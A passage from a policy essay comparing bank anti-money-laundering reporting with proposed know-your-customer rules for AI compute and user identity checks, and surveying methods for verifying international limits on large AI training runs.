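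Defenders of the rules cite investigators' results. Almost 89 per cent of the criminal cases run by the US tax authority, the IRS, had a report on file about the main suspect (IRS 2026), and in 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people connected to such reports. But a suspect who runs a cash business will have many currency reports on file, whether or not they helped the investigation. The share of IRS investigations that began with a report, 11.7 per cent, is a better measure of the reports' contribution. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) started nine out of ten of these investigations, although banks file more than four times as many currency reports as SARs.

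In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) concludes from these figures that the system does not work. He is a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, where Pilon had criticised the chemical inspections. He reaches 275 by applying the IRS percentages to an estimate of 2,631 investigations. The full 11.7 per cent would be about 308, so he seems to have counted only the cases that began with SARs. His total also leaves out investigations by the FBI and every other agency. His main argument, which does not depend on the total, is that if the reports mostly help once the police already suspect somebody, the police could get the same information with a warrant.

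Police who rely on warrants may not know which bank to send one to, and may miss crimes that only a bank has noticed. Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act partly solves the first problem by letting FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions whether they have an account for a named suspect. In 2025 it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and institutions found 64,259 matches. The police need credible evidence against the suspect but not a warrant, and banks send nothing about customers who do not match. If Congress also required a judge's approval, these requests could replace much of what the police get from currency reports while exposing far fewer people. They could not replace the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that alert investigators to unknown crimes.

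The costs are easier to measure than the benefits. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on the work. That is about $3,750 per SAR, though the money also paid for identity checks and currency reports. A later Bank Policy Institute survey found that one SAR took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. Estimates for the whole economy, such as the $59 billion a year that Anthony uses, come from a company that sells compliance products. Among the 11 banks in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the smallest spent about 2 per cent of operating costs on compliance and the largest less than 1 per cent.

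Authorities recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that governments seized around 0.2 per cent of it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, later estimated that member states confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits. In a 2020 article, Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policy takes less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money worldwide and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered. All three estimates depend on guesses about how much criminals earn, but the recovered share would still be small if those guesses were ten times too high.

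Recovering criminal money is only one purpose of the rules. Defenders argue that they also deter crime by making such money expensive to use, but nobody can count the crimes that did not happen. The US government could at least find out much more about how its agencies use the reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) says GAO found in 2022 that the Justice Department was not giving FinCEN the data on its use of the reports that the law requires. GAO also noted that FinCEN's own user surveys for 2018 to 2022 had response rates of 2 to 10 per cent.

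### TD Bank and the limits of private monitoring

How well the system works depends on the banks that run it. In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the Bank Secrecy Act and to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in all. Prosecutors said it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring between 2018 and 2024. Managers had held the compliance budget flat while the bank grew.

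Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts. One man laundered over $470 million, often by bringing large amounts of cash to branches, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Staff joked about the laundering. The launderers seem to have looked for a careless bank, which supports the claim by defenders of the rules that monitoring at other banks deters criminals. It also suggests that the rules partly push criminals to the weakest bank instead of stopping them.

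A bank that reports a suspicious client does not have to stop serving that client. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, which showed that large banks had reported clients and then continued to move their money. Police sometimes want an account kept open so they can watch it, but banks also earn fees from such clients. The official who leaked the files went to prison for six months. The leak also showed how much a breach of the database holding these reports could expose about people never charged with a crime.

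### Why most flagged customers are innocent

Criminals are rare among bank customers, so even a good test mostly flags honest people. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 100 are criminals. Its software flags 90 per cent of the criminals and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| | Criminals | Honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
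| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Of the roughly 10,100 people flagged, 90 are guilty, fewer than one in a hundred. The software is still useful, because a flagged customer is 89 times as likely to be a criminal as a customer picked at random. But for half of the flagged customers to be guilty, the software could wrongly flag only about one honest customer in 11,000.

Banks therefore have employees review the alerts. If the reviewers were as accurate as the software and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would report 81 criminals and about 100 honest customers, so nearly half of those reported would be guilty. In practice they would do worse, because they look at the same odd payments that triggered the false alerts. The review also reduces privacy, because employees have to examine the finances of 9,999 honest people to clear most of them.

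The bank could instead concentrate on a group in which criminals are more common. If 80 of the 100 criminals were among 50,000 high-risk customers, the same software would flag 72 criminals and about 500 honest people in that group, so roughly one in eight of the people flagged would be a criminal. This is the argument for risk ratings, but they burden honest people who share a trade, a nationality or a pattern of payments with criminals. In the industry study, the banks rated about 2.4 million customers as high risk, and investigators followed up on 0.3 per cent of them.

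A customer wrongly flagged by a bank may never find out, or may find out only when the bank closes the account. By contrast, when there is a false alarm at a reprocessing plant, inspectors measure the plutonium again, and the operator can take part.

### Closed accounts

No American rule requires a bank to close an account after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), but banks often close accounts after filing several. They also drop whole categories of customer, a practice known as de-risking. A small money transfer company might bring a bank a few thousand dollars a year in fees, while one missed criminal could cost the bank millions, so closing the account makes commercial sense even if the company is almost certainly honest. The bank cannot reveal that it filed a report, so it usually gives no reason for the closure.

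In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of the companies that sent money to Somalia. By some estimates it had handled up to 80 per cent of such payments from the United States. Somalia had hardly any banks that foreigners would deal with, and many families there relied on money from relatives abroad for food and school fees. Some senders turned to couriers carrying cash, which is much harder for the authorities to trace than a transfer.

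Charities have the same problem, because they send money to the places that banks consider riskiest. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profit groups, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported difficulties with banks. The most common was delayed transfers, which affected about 37 per cent of the charities, while about 6 per cent had lost an account. Migrants may fail the initial identity check if they have no settled address or no document that the bank accepts.

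Defenders of the rules reply that banks are overreacting, and regulators have repeatedly told banks not to treat all charities or money transfer companies as high risk. That has changed little, because banks still face fines for missing criminals and no penalty for refusing honest customers. The European Union took a more effective approach in 2014, when it gave all legal residents, including asylum seekers, the right to a basic bank account. Banks must still check identity and may refuse an account that would break anti-money-laundering laws.

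### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has reduced several of the reporting duties, most drastically the one on company ownership. The Corporate Transparency Act, enacted in January 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, so that criminals could not hide behind anonymous shell companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every American company. This cut the number of businesses that had to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), and agencies largely stopped searching the database.

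FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information that Americans had already submitted. Small businesses had complained about the burden, but a federal appeals court had rejected the claim that the Act violated the Fourth Amendment, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. The Act remains in force, so a later administration could restore the reporting duty. Banks must still ask their company customers about ownership, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*. However, a shell company that never opens an American account can now stay anonymous. A shopkeeper who deposits more than $10,000 in cash still appears in a federal database.

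The rules on suspicious activity are loosening more slowly. In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that they need not file a SAR merely because a customer's cash deposits are close to $10,000, or record their reasons each time they decide not to file. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to let banks shift effort from low-risk to higher-risk customers. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, and would generally limit major enforcement to "significant or systemic" failures. When the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in July, Governor Michael Barr objected that this standard might make it harder to show that a bank was breaking the rules, as Mondaq's *The Federal Reserve Proposes New Anti-Money Laundering Rules For Banks* reports. TD Bank's failures would easily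 have met the standard, but it would be harder to apply to a bank whose monitoring is getting worse but has not yet failed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress on 15 September 2026 that he was also considering higher reporting thresholds that take into account how long a bank has known the customer. A FinCEN analysis cited by GAO estimated that doubling both thresholds in 2018 would have cut currency reports by 65 per cent and SARs by 21 per cent. The IRS defends the present level. In nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025, the main suspect had a currency report for less than $20,000, but that doesn't show how many cases would have failed without the small reports.

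In November 2026 FinCEN also withdrew a 2020 plan that would have made banks record and pass on identifying details for international transfers of more than $250. The threshold stays at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). But in March 2025, to find drug cartels' money, the Treasury had ordered money transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postal districts of Texas and California near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. Businesses sued, and the Treasury raised the figure to $1,000 that September. Most of the customers were people sending wages home or cashing a pay cheque, so the order monitored a whole population because of where it lived.

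In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling regulators to stop pressing banks to avoid customers who might harm their reputation. He complained that banks had refused customers for their politics or religion, and that federal officials had suggested flagging payments that mentioned "Trump" or "MAGA" after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. But the order did not change the fines for banks that miss criminals. It also kept the ban on revealing a SAR, so a Somali money transfer company that lost its account would still not learn why. Britain gives customers more protection. For contracts made since April 2026, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice and a written reason before it closes an account, though it can withhold both if it suspects a serious crime.

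## Know-your-customer rules for computing power

A developer that does not own enough AI chips can rent them in data centres run by a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google. Much like a bank, the cloud company has a contract with the customer, sends the bills and can close the account. Since 2023, researchers and American officials have tried to use this position to find out who is training powerful models. Their proposals differ greatly in how many people would have to identify themselves.

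### The Egan and Heim scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies check any customer whose total compute passed a threshold. It suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March and which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time.

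A cloud company can measure compute without looking at what the customer is doing. It bills by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) and knows how many operations each type of chip can do in that time. A training run that uses 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, enough for 10^26 FLOP, takes about 130 million chip-hours. A university group that rents 100 of these chips for a month uses 72,000, or 1/1,800 as many. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it. They suggest warning customers at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cutting off anyone who reaches it without completing the checks.

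A company above the threshold would provide its registration documents, the names of its directors and a general description of how it planned to use the compute. Its key staff and owners would provide their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The cloud company would verify all this, keep records and watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would report customers to the government only if they matched an official "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on the Entity List, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need. A director's current post at a research institute in a "country of concern" could also count, so some honest scientists would attract suspicion because of where they work, much as honest bank customers do.

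As in banking, customers could also evade the scheme by structuring, which here means splitting work among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold at each. This is harder with compute than with cash, because a large training run works best on a single cluster of closely connected chips. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies could compare customers through private set intersection, a technique that shows two companies only the names that appear on both their lists. American competition law might restrict even this. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends also monitoring AI use below the threshold, partly to catch structuring, but this would cover many of the smaller customers that the threshold was meant to exempt.

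Shell companies have become a bigger problem since 2023. Egan and Heim expected the new federal register of company owners to help, but FinCEN exempted every American company from it in March 2025. A cloud company would now have to find out for itself who owns or controls a customer.

The most serious gap is that several of the largest developers own their data centres, so no cloud company checks them. Egan and Heim say the scheme could extend to companies that use their own chips, but such a company would be reporting on itself. They also point out that American banks mostly ignored the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

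### What a cloud company could verify and enforce

Heim and seven co-authors took the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. A cloud company would protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify some of what its customers told it and enforce the rules.

Verification mostly means telling training apart from inference. The chips in a large training run work together for weeks, while inference consists of many small, independent jobs. The cloud company already knows which chips the customer ordered, how they are connected and how long they run, so it can probably work out which kind it is hosting. It cannot tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

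*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that confidential computing may eventually solve this problem. This technology keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, so the cloud company cannot read it. With further research, the same hardware might let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it ran the safety test, without revealing anything else.

Enforcing the rules would change a cloud company's role much more than keeping records would. The company might refuse to rent chips to a developer without a licence, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. It could not wait for a hearing before shutting down a worm, but a developer that lost its chips because of a mistaken risk profile could go out of business. American banking rules are a poor model here, since a bank that closes an account usually gives no reason. A licensing scheme would need to provide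 written reasons and a quick appeal, except in emergencies.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The U.S. government wanted cloud companies to identify their customers before AI training became a concern. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers so that their attacks seem to come from inside the United States, where the National Security Agency may not monitor networks. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. Industry resistance stalled the plan until President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI revived it and added a duty to report foreign training runs.

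*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The first of the rule's two duties was to identify foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them. Cloud companies and their resellers would have had to collect names, addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which customers connected. This duty applied however little computing power a customer used, and the definition of cloud services was broad enough to include free trials. In practice, a company would have had to ask all its customers for information to find out which were foreign.

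The second duty applied when a foreign customer wanted to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The cloud company would report the training run's expected compute, its start and end dates, some details of the model, and the customer's security practices, including any past breaches. If the department decided that a customer or a country posed a threat, it could use "special measures" to make cloud companies close accounts or refuse to open them.

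The public could comment until 29 April 2024, but the main objections were already familiar. Before the proposal appeared, executives at Amazon and other companies had resisted collecting users' personal information, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash*. Allison and Triolo thought cloud companies would have to take customers' word for their safety tests and past breaches. A French expert group warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow other countries' AI development.

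Some lawyers doubted that the President had the power to impose these rules. Both executive orders relied on a 1977 law that lets him restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, mostly through sanctions. Freshfields' *Does the IaaS order represent the emergence of anti-cloud laundering law* argues that the 2021 order was really a new regulation of an American industry.

The privacy objection is much stronger against the first duty than the second. *U.S. "Know Your Customer" Proposal* warned that the first duty would end anonymous use of the cloud, which matters to users such as a foreign journalist who rents a cheap server to publish a website. The duty might not have stopped capable hackers either. An intelligence service can supply false documents, or it can take over an honest customer's account, which no check at sign-up would prevent. The second duty would have covered only the few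 foreign companies able to pay for a very large training run.

Supporters deny that such rules amount to surveillance. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that cloud companies would share customers' identities but not the content of their work, and that banks do the same without monitoring their customers' finances. The first claim is fair, but the second is wrong because American banks monitor payments all the time and report suspicious ones to the government. If cloud rules copied bank rules beyond the identity check, they would also cover what customers do.

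The Commerce Department meant to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but did not. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the instruction behind the training reports. He left in place his own 2021 order on identifying customers, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

### The position at the end of 2026

The government has since returned to customer checks through export controls. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, data centres need a licence to rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies, a much lower threshold than the one Egan and Heim had in mind.

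The rule also covers a customer that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Anyone already providing such access has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS expects exporters to keep records of each data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia therefore has to ask its European and Indian customers who owns them, to identify any Chinese owners.

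But the rule does not require anybody to report a training run. A French company training a model for itself can rent any amount of compute without needing a licence, however dangerous the model. The rule uses the methods of Egan and Heim's scheme to keep computing power away from particular countries, but it does little to warn the government about dangerous models, which was the scheme's other purpose.

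The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would settle whether BIS may control rented computing. It would let BIS extend export controls to remote access to an item if its use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that BIS would decide which goods, countries and customers to cover. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

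The Senate had not voted on the bill by late July. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Eastland does not name this one among them. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's supporters have given opponents of the November rule grounds to argue that BIS exceeded its authority. In December 2025 the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), announcing the Senate version, stated that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remote access to American-controlled chips. BIS claimed that authority eleven months later, without the new law.

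### Lu's constitutional argument

If Congress did pass a law on monitoring compute, courts would have to decide how far it could go. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the government can probably make cloud companies report objective usage figures. Forcing them to give it access to customers' encrypted data may be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and forcing them to build a tool to decrypt the data may be compelled speech under the First Amendment.

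The argument about usage figures rests on the third-party doctrine, because customers share these figures with the cloud company. The U.S. Supreme Court has weakened the doctrine since Lu wrote. In June 2026, it held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained a suspect's phone location data from Google. A lower court had found no search because the data covered only two hours and he had shared it voluntarily. But the Supreme Court based its decision on the privacy of a person's location, and a company's total chip-hours do not show where anybody has been.

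Detailed usage figures are riskier. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people were doing inside. The court found these searches reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals very little, but a continuous record of network traffic might show a competitor when a company was about to finish a new model.

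The best objection to Lu's first claim may come from the cloud companies, since the third-party doctrine does not take away their rights in their own records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not first challenge the demand before a neutral official. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a law that would have made Airbnb send the city its hosts' details every month. But in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. A duty to report a few enormous training runs looks much more like the bank reports than like Airbnb's list of hosts, but a duty to send a monthly list of every cloud customer would not.

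Lu's second claim is about what customers store and compute. The Fourth Amendment does not bind a company that inspects its customers' data for its own reasons, but a company that does so on government orders may count as the government's agent. Cloud companies could reply that customers consented to inspection in the terms of service, but this reply is weak if the law makes every cloud company include the same term, since customers then have no way to refuse.

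A better reply is that the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Courts already let workplace inspectors use administrative warrants, which need no evidence against the owner. Congress could similarly require a warrant for a limited inspection of a developer above the compute threshold. Lu's claim is therefore a strong objection to continuous access to everybody's data, but a much weaker one to occasional inspections of a few licensed developers.

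Her third claim, on decryption tools, has never been properly tested. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected that the order forced it to speak. The EFF supported Apple and argued that signing the code was a kind of endorsement, because iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The FBI then paid an unidentified company almost $1 million to break into the phone and withdrew its request, as *Code Speak* (2018) recounts. No appeals court ruled on the argument.

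I think this is the weakest of Lu's claims. Courts have said that source code can be speech, but they also consider what the code does, and a decryption tool mainly unlocks data. Since 1994 American law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can listen in, and no court has struck that law down as compelled speech. The precedent is limited, though, because the law does not make a company decrypt messages when it lacks the key. In a later note in the same journal, Silva still calls a related claim, that forcing developers to include approved code is compelled editorial speech, an "emerging argument".

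A stronger objection to decryption tools is that a tool that lets an inspector read a developer's encrypted data, including model weights, would also let a thief read it. A government that wanted to keep dangerous models from spreading would be weakening the protection around them. Reporting total compute avoids this problem because it requires no decryption.

### Identity checks on people who use AI models

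Rules for renting compute affect few people as long as the threshold is high, but checks on people who use finished models can affect far more. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. AI companies mostly limit identity checks to particular functions, which greatly reduces the number of people checked. For example, ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity, which is a rough upper limit on how many might have a professional reason to ask for restricted cyber functions.

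| Check | Who has to identify themselves | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Developers of the largest models, with their directors and owners | A handful of companies in 2023 |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Companies renting from foreign data centres that buy advanced American chips | Probably thousands |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 | Foreign cloud customers, and in practice many Americans who had to show they were not foreign | Probably millions |
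| Checks for restricted cyber functions | Security workers who want them | Up to about 5.5 million |
| Checks on all chatbot users | Everyone | 800 million a week for ChatGPT alone |

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its models through their own software. To use some advanced models and features, someone in the organisation had to provide a government identity document, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI began letting security workers verify their identity so that its models would refuse fewer of their requests for help with tasks such as finding software flaws.

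For biology, companies have relied more on vetting institutions. In 2025 OpenAI started a special access programme that gave approved life science organisations a less restricted version of GPT-5. That May, Anthropic began blocking certain dangerous biological requests to Claude Opus 4 and said it could exempt vetted users. An independent researcher, or a scientist at a small laboratory in a poor country, may find it hard to pass this kind of vetting, as charities do with banks.

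Developers complained on OpenAI's forum about the 2025 check. Some did not want to give a passport and a picture of their face to Persona, the outside company that ran it, and others could not get verified. Developers had reason to worry about how their documents would be stored. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users from a contractor. Many had sent these in to prove their age.

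An identity check does not show what a person intends. The September 11 hijackers' genuine documents did not reveal their plot to the banks. A check does let a company ban a person instead of an account, and it gives police a name if something goes wrong. But unlike a cloud company that sees only chip-hours, an AI company can often read what its customers ask, so a check can attach a real identity to a long record of private questions.

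AI companies could reduce this risk by keeping users' identities separate from the records of what they do. A university or professional body could confirm that someone is a qualified virologist and issue a digital credential, which the AI company would check instead of a passport. If the virologist later misused the model, police with a warrant could get the name from the issuer.

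## Proposals for international inspection of AI data centres

A government can order cloud companies in its territory to check their customers, but it cannot give orders to a rival state. A limit on AI development that bound both the United States and China would need inspectors whom both accepted, as nuclear and chemical limits do. No country has agreed to such inspections, though researchers have described in some detail how they might work.

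Suppose the two countries agree that nobody will carry out a training run of more than 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American reporting threshold that Trump revoked in 2025. A run of that size takes about 1.3 billion chip-hours on H100s, or 600,000 chips working for 90 days. Inspectors would have to find out how many chips each country has, where they are and what they are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four tasks:

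1. Confirm that the work each data centre declares really happened as described.
2. Confirm that this work obeys the rule.
3. Confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Confirm that nobody is running large numbers of chips outside the declaration.

A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst, so doing one task well cannot make up for doing another badly. The second task is easy under a simple size limit, because inspectors only have to add up the declared operations. The IAEA failed at the fourth task in Iraq.

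### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start counting AI chips with existing methods. Each country would declare its AI data centres and list their chips by serial number, and inspectors would check a random sample. If a data centre declared 100,000 chips but had secretly moved 5,000 elsewhere, an inspector who checked 60 at random would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time. If it had moved only 500, the chance would be about 26 per cent.

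Cameras and guarded exits would cover the time between visits. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how American inspectors did a similar job for 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, watching every lorry that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips and inspectors could follow each chip from there. Millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has kept a central record of them. If inspectors failed to find 5 per cent of 4 million H100s, the missing 200,000 could complete the forbidden training run in about nine months.

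A lost chip gives off no radiation and looks much like any other computer part. Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, but they probably cannot tell whether it holds AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore trust chip tracking more than searches for secret buildings, although they think a search might work for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. A violator could avoid such sites by spreading a training run over 120 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Training across distant sites is less efficient today, but researchers are improving it. Chips that report their own location would help as long as a powerful state could not extract their secret keys.

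### Accounting for the chips' work

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can use the kind of subtraction that nuclear inspectors apply to plutonium:

Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors verify 190 million, the 26 million left unexplained are 2 per cent of what the forbidden run needs, so this data centre cannot have carried it out alone. But 50 data centres with the same gap could have done it together, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the country.

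Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to check the total. If the chips drew more electricity than the declared work needed, or the work took longer than it should, inspectors would ask why. The estimates would be rough, partly because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10^25 operations in theory but takes 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated operations and use the time for undeclared work.

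### Checking a training run without seeing the model

A developer could prove what its chips did by handing over its model weights, data and code, but these are the secrets it most wants to protect. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this, which later designs build on:

1. During training, the data centre regularly saves a copy of the model and logs a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the copy, and nobody can work back from it to the weights.
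2. The developer records the data, settings and random numbers it used between one saved copy and the next, so that somebody else could repeat each stretch of training.
3. Inspectors pick a few stretches at random and repeat them in a sealed facility. They check that each ends with the same model that the developer saved, and that the saved copies match the hashes.

The developer logs the hashes before it knows which stretches the inspectors will pick. If it faked 5 per cent of the hashes, re-running 60 stretches would expose it about 95 per cent of the time, as with the missing chips. In a run with 10,000 stretches, the inspectors would repeat only 0.6 per cent of the work.

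The results will not match exactly, because different chips can round the same calculation differently. Inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheat may be able to invent results that fall within the allowed margin. Researchers have designed extra tests to detect such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved.

The inspectors supply and operate the computers in the sealed facility, so they can trust the result. The host controls the room, blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and checks what they carry out, so that only the verdict leaves. A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, while a pass or a fail is one bit, so a thief could learn almost nothing about the weights from even thousands of verdicts. But a government might consider the code it sends in as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons,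 and the two countries would have to build a facility that both trusted.

With confidential computing, the chip itself would serve as the sealed room. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspectors supply encrypted tests, and the chip decrypts both only for a program that the two sides have examined in advance. The chip then signs the result to show which program produced it. Several chip designers already sell or plan versions of this technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit.

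The security features in current chips would probably not withstand a determined state. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student working on a laptop, broke an Intel security component that held a high security certificate. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

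### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could also make a forbidden training run impractical, without looking at any code, by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between them. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras. The slow connections would hinder a common method of training, in which groups of chips work on different data and constantly share adjustments to the model. The data centre could still answer users' questions, because a pod doing that needs to send out only text.

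Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each pod must send 2 trillion bytes of adjustments at every step. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, each step would take about four and a half hours, and a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. The same connection could carry text answers for a great many users. But if engineers learned to train with one four-hundredth of the communication, the run would take about six and a half weeks. The limit would also hamper permitted work with images and video. Even so, Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the best options if governments need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment.

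They say most of the other methods need years of research, though giving inspectors closer access can sometimes make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector can read the code running on a chip without new hardware, but learns far more than is needed to check compliance with the agreement.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

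| Layer | How it would detect a forbidden run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of its work | Existing chips may be easy to hack |
| Devices that tap the connections between chips | Inspectors compare samples of the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work and re-run a sample | Rough estimates and unsolved technical problems |
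| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The last three need little or no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that at least one did. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. AI systems that take over research work will reduce the number of people who need to know about a violation.

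Thousands of people worked at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. This is a warning against calculating the odds of a whistleblower as if each employee decided independently. People in a closed state fear the same punishment and hear the same official story, so if one stays silent, the others probably will too. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, which would help, but only if the state allowed them.

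The layers differ in the harm they could do. A device that taps connections between chips could spy on a developer, so both countries would have to examine its design and limit what it transmits. Some versions would also lock the chips so that they ran only approved work. This would build the limit into the hardware, but whoever controlled the approvals could shut down a rival's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone takes such a step.

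Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. Both could retaliate against an attack, however, and Iran's experience since 2025 will make weaker states more cautious about disclosing their sites.

Most people would see little of these inspections. Baker and colleagues propose covering only organisations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, partly because checks on smaller users would extend to ordinary computers. Inspectors could therefore miss a dangerous model that somebody runs on a small scale.

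### What studies of older treaties found

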